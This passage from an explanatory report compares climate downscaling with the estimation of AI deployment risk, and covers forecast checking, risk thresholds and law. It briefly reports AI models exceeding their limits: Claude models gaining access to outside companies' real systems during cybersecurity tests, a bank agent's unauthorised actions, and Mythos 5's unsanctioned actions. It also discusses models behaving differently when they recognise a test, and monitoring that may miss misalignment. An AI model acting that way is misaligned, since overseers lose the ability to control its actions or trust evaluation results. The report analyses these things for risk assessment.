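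Perfect prognosis uses no model output in the fitting. In this example, weather records show that the region as a whole averaged 25°C in July, and that the town warmed by 1.2 degrees for every degree of regional warming. The planner then inserts the model's regional temperature for 2080. The method assumes that the model is right about the region. The model was a degree too cold in the past (24°C instead of 25°C), and if it is still a degree too cold in 2080, the answer should be 31.8°C.

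Model output statistics is the general term for corrections fitted to a model's own output, including bias adjustment and quantile mapping. They compensate for the model's usual errors but are specific to that model.

### Dynamical downscaling and machine-learning hybrids

Dynamical downscaling runs a second physical simulation, called a regional climate model, over a limited area. The regional model takes the weather at the area's edges from the global model and calculates the weather inside on a finer grid, usually of 10 to 50 km. This can reproduce local effects that the global model lacks. The 2021 assessment by the IPCC, the UN body that reviews climate research, gives the example of the Mistral and the Bora, cold winds that blow down valleys to the Mediterranean. Simulations on a 50 km grid did not reproduce them realistically, but simulations on a 12 km grid were much better.

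The obstacle is the computing power required. *Dynamical-generative downscaling of climate model ensembles* (Lopez-Gomez, Wan and colleagues, 2024) states that the computing power needed to simulate the whole globe at 100 km resolution would not be enough to simulate an area the size of Spain at 10 km.

Their team at Google therefore used machine learning to replace the part that took the most computing. A regional model first refines the global output to 45 km. A diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators, then adds the detail down to 9 km. The team trained it on one global model's projection, which a regional model had refined to 9 km, and tested it on projections from eight global models. Its error was more than 40% lower than that of a widely used statistical method on every variable they compared. In *Zooming in*, Lopez-Gomez and Russell (2025) estimate that this approach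 takes 85% less computing for the eight models, because only one of them needs the full physical simulation.

The 40% measures how closely the hybrid reproduced the regional model's results for 2095 and 2096. Nobody has observed those years, so if the regional model is wrong about them, a perfect copy would be wrong too.

Wan, Lopez-Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Regional climate risk assessment from climate models using probabilistic machine learning*, trained another Google system, GenFocal, on data from 1980 to 1999 and tested it against a reconstruction of the real weather from 2010 to 2019. They report that its bias in estimating five-day spells of dangerous heat was 44% and 57% lower than that of two statistical methods. In projections of extreme heat in western US cities up to 2080, the statistical methods gave nearly uniform warming, while GenFocal and a regional model both showed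 much less warming in coastal San Diego than in inland cities such as Phoenix.

### What goes wrong, and how climate scientists found out

All the statistical methods assume that the relation between coarse and local values will stay the same as the climate changes. Climate scientists call this the stationarity assumption. They can't test it directly because the observations they would need don't exist yet.

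Lanzante, Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *Some Pitfalls in Statistical Downscaling of Future Climate*, used a simulated future instead. They treated the output of a global model with an unusually fine 25 km grid as the real world. They then blurred a copy to 200 km, fitted quantile mapping to the simulated years 1979 to 2008, and checked how well it recovered the fine detail at the end of the century.

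At a point in south Florida, the blurred cell covered both land and sea, so its July temperatures were lower and steadier than those on land. Quantile mapping corrected this almost perfectly for the past. But most July days in the future were hotter than any in the blurred model's past, so they had no matching rank in the past data. The method used a simple rule for extreme values instead, and the results were far too hot. A variant that subtracted the average seasonal temperature before the mapping and added it back afterwards did well in both periods. The two variants were almost indistinguishable on past data, so a planner couldn't have used that data to choose between them.

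Downscaling was still better than using the raw global model in most places. Lanzante and colleagues cite a test in which one method reduced temperature errors by about 50% in the past and by 30% to 40% in the future. *Machine Learning in Climate Downscaling* reports the same pattern in newer methods and calls it the "performance paradox": models that do very well on past data can do much worse in a changed climate.

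A correction can also make a bad model look good. Maraun and colleagues showed this by "correcting" simulated temperatures from the Southern Ocean to match winter rainfall in Europe, on the opposite side of the globe. The result looked reasonable even for years they had left out of the fitting.

Correction can even reverse a projected change. Suppose a model puts 8, 4 and 2 units of rain in the south, middle and north of a region, but the true amounts are 2, 4 and 8. The correction multiplies the model's rain by 0.25, 1 and 4. The model projects that its rain belt will move north, giving 3, 10 and 2 units. After correction these become 0.75, 10 and 8, so the heaviest rain appears to move south, from the north to the middle. Maraun and colleagues found this kind of reversal in a model that placed Atlantic storms too far south. *Should we apply bias correction to global and regional climate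 model data?* (Ehret, Zehe and colleagues, 2012) concludes that the way scientists often use bias correction "hides rather than reduces uncertainty".

The usual safeguard is to fit a correction on one period and test it on another. Maraun and Widmann (2018), in *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading*, show with a few lines of algebra why this fails for climate projections. The correction adds the past difference between observation and model to the model's later value, so the error left in the test period is:

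**remaining error = (model later + observed past − model past) − observed later = change in the model − change in the observations**

The size of the original error cancels out, so a model that was 3 degrees wrong and one that was 30 degrees wrong will both pass if they warm by the same amount as the real climate. Over a few decades, natural fluctuations largely determine whether the modelled and real changes match, so passing is mostly luck. In one of Maraun and Widmann's examples, rainfall from Mozambique passed the test when used as rainfall for the border of Norway and Finland, while a sensible correction for the Norwegian town of Bodø failed.

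Maraun and colleagues recommend testing features that the correction did not adjust. Cold air sometimes settles on the floor of California's Central Valley, leaving it colder than the mountains above. A corrected global model got the average difference between valley and mountain right, at 2 degrees, but gave almost the same difference every day and so missed these reversals. GenFocal's results on hurricane tracks and long heatwaves are good evidence partly because its designers did not train it specifically to reproduce either.

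### Added value and the growth of uncertainty

Finer output isn't necessarily more accurate, so climate scientists ask whether downscaling has "added value", meaning that it represents the local climate better than the global model does. The answer depends on the place and the variable. The IPCC has high confidence that fine grids are necessary for coastal and mountain winds, and *Realised added value in dynamical downscaling of Australian climate change*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, reports that regional models consistently improved on global ones across Australia. But regional models also inherit errors from the global model. If the global model puts storms on the wrong path, a detailed map of rainfall on each hillside may be of little use.

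Errors also accumulate on the way to a decision. Wilby and Dessai (2010), in *Robust adaptation to climate change*, describe a cascade of uncertainty that runs from how society will develop, through emissions, global models and downscaling, to local impacts and the responses to them. The number of possible answers grows at each step. With three emissions scenarios, five global models, three downscaling methods and two flood models, a town has 90 estimates of its future flood risk. Wilby and Dessai conclude that planners should look for measures that work reasonably well across the whole range, instead of waiting for the range to narrow.

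Customers of commercial risk services may never see that range. *Why climate data matters to climate-related financial risk assessments* (Frank and Chegwidden, 2022) describes a market in which property websites show climate risk scores to home buyers and the European Central Bank used a consultancy's data to test how banks would cope with climate hazards. Most companies selling such data did not disclose their methods, although the choice of downscaling method can change the result. It was also unclear whether they told clients how uncertain their figures were. A buyer who sees a precise-looking score for a single address can't tell whether another company would have scored the same house very differently.

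### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* argues that AI companies' risk practices seem to be developing in isolation. A web search found no publication that applies lessons from climate downscaling to AI risk, so the comparison below is a new argument.

Both fields start from a general source and need a local answer. They also have a similar choice between fitting a relation to past data and simulating the local conditions. Most of the climate methods have a fairly close equivalent:

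| Climate method | Equivalent for an AI deployment | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Delta change | Multiply the current failure rate by the change in a test score between the old model and the new one | Real failures change in proportion to the score |
| Model output statistics | Fit a line to earlier models' test scores and their failure rates in real use | The new model falls on the same line |
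| Perfect prognosis | Use hospital records to relate staff errors to injuries, then insert the AI's forecast error rate | The forecast is right, and AI errors injure patients as often as staff errors |
| Dynamical downscaling | Replay real conversations with the new model | The simulated environment behaves like the real product |
| Hybrid | Replay conversations, then correct for the replay's error on the previous model | That error stays the same |

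Delta change may be the most useful of these for a small organisation. If the pharmacy's present assistant gives 10 dangerous answers a year and scores 4% on a relevant test, and the new model scores 2%, the forecast is 5 a year. The pharmacy doesn't need to know why its own rate differs from the test score, as long as the ratio between them stays the same. The Florida example gives reason to doubt that it will. A new model may fail in ways the old one never did, and the past ratio would then be little help in forecasting its dangerous answers.

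Reweighting also depends on a stationarity assumption, and Pearl and Bareinboim want analysts to state such assumptions openly. Climate scientists are further along in doing this. The IPCC's assessment lists the assumptions each method needs to describe the present climate and the additional ones it needs for the future. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds that AI companies' safety frameworks often leave implicit how evaluation results translate into the severity and likelihood of harm. A company could publish a list like the IPCC's without any new research.

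In both fields, errors in the source data carry over into the results. NC CASC notes that if mountain weather stations are too sparse to record all the snow, a statistical method trained on their data will project too little snow. Likewise, if a hospital fits its risk estimates to incident reports, those estimates will leave out whatever its staff failed to report.

To tell which errors come from the global model and which from their own, regional modellers run the regional model with a reconstruction of real past weather at its edges instead of the global model's output. Any large errors that remain come mainly from the regional model. OpenAI's researchers did something very similar when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4.

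As in climate downscaling, it also matters whether a detailed forecast improves on a simpler one. For AI, the obvious baseline is the previous release's failure rate, which is easy to look up. On average, OpenAI's simulation was no more accurate than this baseline. A hospital that pays for a detailed estimate should ask its supplier whether the method has done better.

### Where it breaks down

The most important difference is that climate models are based on physical laws. Energy and mass are conserved in a valley just as they are over an ocean, so a regional model can credibly simulate weather that nobody has yet observed there. No comparable laws describe how a tired nurse will phrase a question or how often a bank clerk will approve a payment without reading it, so an analyst can simulate these people but has no equations to rule out an unrealistic simulation.

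AI evaluators have a partial substitute, because they can test the same model that the hospital will use, whereas a climate model only approximates the atmosphere. The uncertainty is therefore mostly about the users, tools and data around the AI model, which is why so much of the error in OpenAI's forecasts came from the simulated environment.

Climate scientists also have much more local data. Thirty years of records from a weather station include 930 July days to which a model can be fitted. A hospital about to install its first assistant has no records, and even a large hospital may never have enough cases of the most serious harms. The relation between test scores and real failure rates is also hard to fit. OpenAI's researchers had three earlier models to use when they fitted lines relating the two.

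More models may not solve this, because each generation lasts only months. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. By the time an analyst has collected enough failures from several models to fit a reliable relation, developers may have changed how they train models, and users may be giving the models different work. The climate is changing too, but slowly enough that a relation fitted to the last 30 years is usually a reasonable guide to the next few years.

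Attackers make it even less safe to assume that the relation between test results and harm is stable. Unlike a storm, a criminal looks for the weakest safeguard, and may read the published test results to find it. A bank that strengthens one check can therefore change where attacks come from. For misuse, the relation depends partly on what defenders do with the test results.

Evaluation awareness has no counterpart in climate science, because a climate model's output doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the error an analyst needs to correct may appear only outside the test. Bias correction then requires data from real use, and a correction fitted to one model may be wrong for a successor that recognises tests more often.

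Finally, AI evaluations are a far less complete starting point than global climate models. A climate model gives a temperature for every cell on every day, so each town has at least a coarse value. AI evaluations cover only selected tasks, so the pharmacy may find results for medical exams and coding but none for questions about doses for premature babies. A climate scientist can also measure how far a town is from the centre of its cell, but researchers have no agreed way to measure how far a coding benchmark is from the pharmacy's questions.

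The cyber risk models described earlier have this problem. In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a modeller replies that relying on only two cyber benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the current approach. Some of the experts had objected that the benchmark task they saw was not really relevant to the attack step they had to estimate. Their task was like estimating a town's temperature from two weather stations in other countries. Expert judgement can help with that, but it isn't downscaling, because the experts have no coarse value for the town that they could refine.

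### What AI evaluators can do that climate scientists can't

A climate scientist who projects the temperature for 2080 will probably have stopped working before anyone can check the projection, but OpenAI could compare its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with two weeks of real use. A developer that releases several models a year can therefore build a record of forecasts and outcomes within a year or two and learn which methods work for which kinds of failure.

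Evaluators can also repeat the experiment, whereas climate scientists cannot rerun the last 30 years with a different ocean. A hospital can give the same 1,000 questions to its old and new assistants, or to the same assistant with and without access to patient records, and see what changes. Because both assistants face the same conditions, this avoids the problem that Maraun and Widmann found with held-out periods, where tests failed because the model's weather and the real weather fluctuated independently. Even elaborate tests can be cheap to repeat, like the runs on AISI's hardest cyber range.

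If the hospital can measure something directly, it may not need to derive it from a distant source. A climate planner can't measure the temperature of 2080, but a hospital can try the assistant on one ward for a month. The trial would replace several steps of the cascade with a single observation, at least for errors common enough to appear in a month.

Estimates of rare, severe harms don't have this advantage. At Righetti's median estimate of 0.15% a year, a deliberately caused epidemic would happen about once in 670 years, so two weeks or even 20 years without one would be almost no evidence that the estimate was right. These estimates have less support than most climate projections, because they can't be checked against events and aren't based on physics.

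## Checking an estimate and deciding what it can be used for

Events may never confirm or refute an annual epidemic risk of 0.15%, but most organisations that deploy AI models worry about more common harms. The bank in the earlier example estimated a 13% annual chance that its agent would cause a material loss. It can start checking that estimate within a month, without waiting for a loss.

### One quiet year

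A first year without a loss would barely help an analyst decide between the 13% estimate and the 2% estimate that comes from the developer's headline rate. The chance of a year without a loss is 87% if the 13% estimate is right and 98% if the 2% estimate is right. An analyst who initially considered the two equally plausible should therefore lower the probability of the 13% estimate only to 47%. It would take about 25 such years in a row to make the 2% estimate 20 times as likely as the other. A single loss in the first year would raise the probability of the 13% estimate to 87%.

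A year without a loss is better evidence against the top of the bank's range, which ran from 1.5% to 74%. If the chance of a loss were 74%, only about one year in four would pass without one. After a year without a loss, the chance of a loss in the following year, averaged over the whole range, falls from 22% to about 15%.

Scoring the forecast after one year doesn't help much either. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a loss as 1 and no loss as 0. Lower scores are better.

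| Outcome | Score for a 13% forecast | Score for a 2% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One year without a loss | 0.017 | 0.0004 |
| One year with a loss | 0.757 | 0.960 |
| Average over 100 forecasts, 13 followed by a loss | 0.113 | 0.125 |

After any year without an incident, the lower forecast scores better whether or not it was right, so a supplier judged on one year would usually do best by forecasting zero. The 13% forecast scores better only over many cases.

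### Counting attempts and blocked actions

The bank's 13% estimate came from three numbers: 142 attempted unauthorised actions a year, 5% of them getting past the checks, and 2% of those causing a material loss. Attempts are frequent enough to count. If the estimate is right, the checks should stop about 135 a year, or 11 a month. The chance of them stopping more than 20 in a given month would be only 0.6%, so the bank could treat such a month as a warning. If the agent were making twice as many attempts as forecast, the bank would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing that warning in the first month.

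A fall in the number of unauthorised actions stopped can mean that the checks are missing more of them. If the checks began to miss 25% of unauthorised actions instead of 5%, the number stopped would fall from 135 to 107 a year, while the number getting through would rise from 7 to 36. The bank therefore has to keep measuring the miss rate separately, by planting unauthorised actions.

Staff can also estimate what each blocked action would have cost. If the 2% estimate is right, about three of the 135 would have caused a material loss. If staff found 15, the 2% would look much too low. This check is limited because the actions that get through may be less obvious and cause larger losses than the blocked ones.

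Counts also depend on how thoroughly people search. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which Claude models gained access to outside companies' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is about 2,600 times lower. The second search covered many kinds of transcript besides cybersecurity tests, and its first stage flagged only 9.2 million for closer review. To compare either rate with a forecast, an analyst has to know which transcripts the forecast covered.

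For the same reason, behavior should be measured the same way before and after release, as it was when OpenAI checked its simulations. Suppose the developer's grader flagged 19 actions per 100,000 tasks and the bank's monitor flags 38. The agent may be behaving worse at the bank, or the monitor may be stricter. Running the developer's grader on a sample of the bank's logs would separate the two explanations. If the developer later replaces its grader, the bank should run both versions for a while, or it won't know whether a change in the count comes from the agent or the new grader.

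### A hundred deployments of one model

A regulator could pool results from many banks. If 100 deployments each have a 13% chance of a loss in a year and their results are independent, usually about 7 to 20 of them will have a loss that year. A count of two would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too high.

But if all 100 use the same model, they share its faults. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has a hidden fault. Each bank has a 24% chance of a loss if the fault exists and a 2% chance if it doesn't, so the correct forecast for every bank is the average, 13%. Yet the regulator will see about 24 losses or about two, and hardly ever 13. If it saw two, it would be wrong to conclude that the forecaster had been careless.

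The correction for similar test prompts applies here too. In this example the correlation between any two banks' results is 0.107, so the number of independent results is:

**100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.107) ≈ 9**

Even ten thousand banks using the same model would provide only about as much evidence as nine independent ones. To check a forecasting method, the regulator needs results from several models, preferably from different developers. It can still use a large group of deployments that share a model to check whether the method ranks them correctly. If the method gave some banks a 5% chance of a loss and others 25%, the second group should have losses more often, whether or not the model has the fault.

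### How well forecasters predicted the laboratory trial

For harms too rare to check in any of these ways, a decision-maker might look for people who have correctly predicted something related. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks in Active Site's trial.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
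|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's prediction fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. So the virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, made the worst predictions of how many novices would succeed at it. The groups were small, though, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

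The superforecasters were also better mainly at predicting how hard the tasks would be. Their medians imply that models would double the success rate, while the virologists' medians imply an increase of only a third. Since the trial found no significant effect, the virologists were arguably closer on how much models help, which is the question that matters most for AI risk. But dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individuals expected.

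The people who best predicted the trial's results gave a median estimate of the overall risk similar to the full group's. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people with the best scores across 12 questions about the trial, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Before the results came out, these 15 gave a median probability of 0.18% for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for everyone. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, so people who predicted the trial about equally well still differed by a factor of more than 70 on the outbreak. After seeing the results, they lowered their median to 0.10%.

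Accurate forecasts about novices in a laboratory are therefore weak evidence that forecasts about epidemics are accurate. Agreement among the forecasters isn't strong evidence either. Their forecasts for hypothetical repeats of the trial converged in the second survey, but by then they had seen one another's answers and could have converged on a wrong number.

### Relying on a developer's conclusion

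Many deployers will have no estimate of their own and will rely on the developer's, such as Anthropic's August 2026 rating of "low" for catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right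 to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

The doubt about detection matters because a "low" risk rating is weaker evidence if the assessment often misses higher risk. Suppose a deployer is 80% confident that a model's risk is low, and that an assessment rates 95% of low-risk models as low. A "low" rating raises the deployer's confidence to only 86% if the assessment also gives that rating to 60% of higher-risk models, but to 97% if it does so for only 10% of them. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for a frontier model.

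Evaluation awareness is one reason the miss rate may be high. METR (2026) raised it in March when reviewing Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as a limitation of the August assessment, along with the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get larger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

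A deployer who adopts Anthropic's rating should therefore ask what it depends on. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, the conclusion may not apply to a deployment with much better tools or to the next model, which a supplier may switch on without the customer doing anything. The rating is also about catastrophes, so it doesn't measure the risk of wrong doses or mistaken payments, and much of the argument for it concerns how Anthropic uses its models internally.

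The deployer may also be unable to see the evidence. In November, METR published a second review of the risks of automating AI research, with far more access than for the first. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves a hospital or bank to rely on METR's judgement as well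 as Anthropic's.

### Whether to set a limit in numbers

An organisation with an estimate still has to decide how much risk it will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. They recommend that a company first choose an acceptable level of risk, then use risk models to work out which capabilities would push risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. The company then sets capability thresholds accordingly and bases its decisions mainly on them. Risk estimates can also inform a release decision directly, but shouldn't settle it alone until they become more reliable.

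SaferAI wants companies to move faster towards numerical risk estimates. Its *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that a company that sets a capability threshold has already chosen a level of risk, even if unknowingly. It describes a typical conversation in which one person considers a set of protections too weak because a certain scenario could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5% and, when asked, says that 5% is acceptable. Further testing couldn't settle whether a 5% chance is acceptable, but without the number the two might never have discovered that they disagreed about this. SaferAI also points to nuclear power, where early risk estimates were poor, but publishing them led to outside criticism that improved the methods.

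The usual objection to such estimates is false precision, and SaferAI suspects that some developers make them privately but don't publish them because numbers seem unserious. The bank's figures show why the worry is reasonable. With a limit of 20% a year, the agent would pass on the median estimate of 13% and fail on the average of 22%. With a limit of 10%, an analyst could pass the agent by dropping the scaffold factor of 1.5, which would lower the median to 9%. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds can encourage such artificially low estimates.

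A verbal rating is just as uncertain as the number behind it, but it doesn't show readers how uncertain. False precision is therefore a better reason to publish the range than to leave out the number. The incentive to underestimate the risk is harder to deal with. It helps if the organisation commits to a method, and to the figure it will compare with the limit, before anyone knows the result. It also helps if someone with no stake in the release checks the inputs.

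Sometimes the evidence is too weak to set any limit. Anterola and colleagues proposed a common trigger for stronger cyber safeguards, met when a model completes a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish at least once. They declined to set one for biology, partly because there are too few past attacks to check an estimate against. They also found no biological test that covers the whole route to harm, is accepted across the field and still distinguishes strong models from one another.

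They did describe what a future trigger might look like, such as a doubling of the chance of success, with the increase coming from the stages that now hold attackers back. Anthropic's trials show how unreliable such a trigger could be with current data. The measured uplift was 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just short of Anthropic's signal of 2, and evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so chance could explain both the rise and the fall. Righetti's model estimates a similar risk and is useful for finding out which inputs matter most, but its estimate would need to be much more reliable to serve as a trigger.

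### What the law requires

Neither of the main laws on frontier models sets a numerical limit on the probability of harm. The EU AI Act requires measures against the most serious risks from general-purpose models to be proportionate and to take severity and probability into account. Developers can sign the Act's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to estimate severity and probability and to decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, but they can give the estimates in words.

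California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues point out that the law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a standard shared by all companies. They also caution against comparing the $1 billion threshold with their own annual totals, because those consist mostly of many small crimes.

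These rules apply to developers and to harms far larger than most deployers have to plan for. The bank's material loss of $1 million is a thousandth of the amount in SB 53. A developer's compliance therefore can't replace the bank's own estimate. However, Anterola and colleagues expect the incident reports that both laws require to improve future estimates.

### What a usable report states

A board can act on an estimate only if it knows what the estimate covers and when it stops being valid. For the bank, the essential entries would be:

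| Entry | The bank's report |
|---|---|
| Harm and period | At least one loss above $1 million from an unauthorised action by the agent, within 12 months |
| Estimate | Median 13%, average 22%, 90% range 1.5% to 74% |
| Main assumptions | Failure rates for routine and agentic tasks match the developer's; 5% of unauthorised actions pass the checks; exactly 2% of those cause a material loss; errors in the inputs are independent |
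| Untested | Tools that only the bank has; tasks in languages the developer didn't test |
| Estimated separately | Theft by employees; instructions that outsiders hide in documents |
| Suitable use | Deciding whether to pay for a second approver |
| Unsuitable use | Comparing the agent with another bank's on the median alone |
| New estimate needed if | The model, tools or permissions change; the agentic share of tasks passes 80%; the checks stop more than 20 unauthorised actions in a month; a safeguard fails |

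The limits in the last row should come from the calculation. An agentic share of 80% would raise the rate of unauthorised actions from 19 to 25 per 100,000 tasks, an increase of about a third. If that increase wouldn't change any decision, the bank could set the limit higher.

News from outside the bank can also make an estimate out of date. METR's review dates the models in Anthropic's August report to 15 July. On 4 August, UK AISI published its account of the unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5, one of those models. Anyone relying on the report's rating would need to find out whether it accounts for those actions.

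Safeguard failures are easy to miss because nothing visible changes. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work did not run on its human feedback platforms, where people test and rate its models, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Any estimate that assumed the filters covered all use would have been wrong for those people, even if every test result behind it was correct. For each safeguard that lowers its estimate, the bank should name someone to check regularly that it is running and which traffic it covers.
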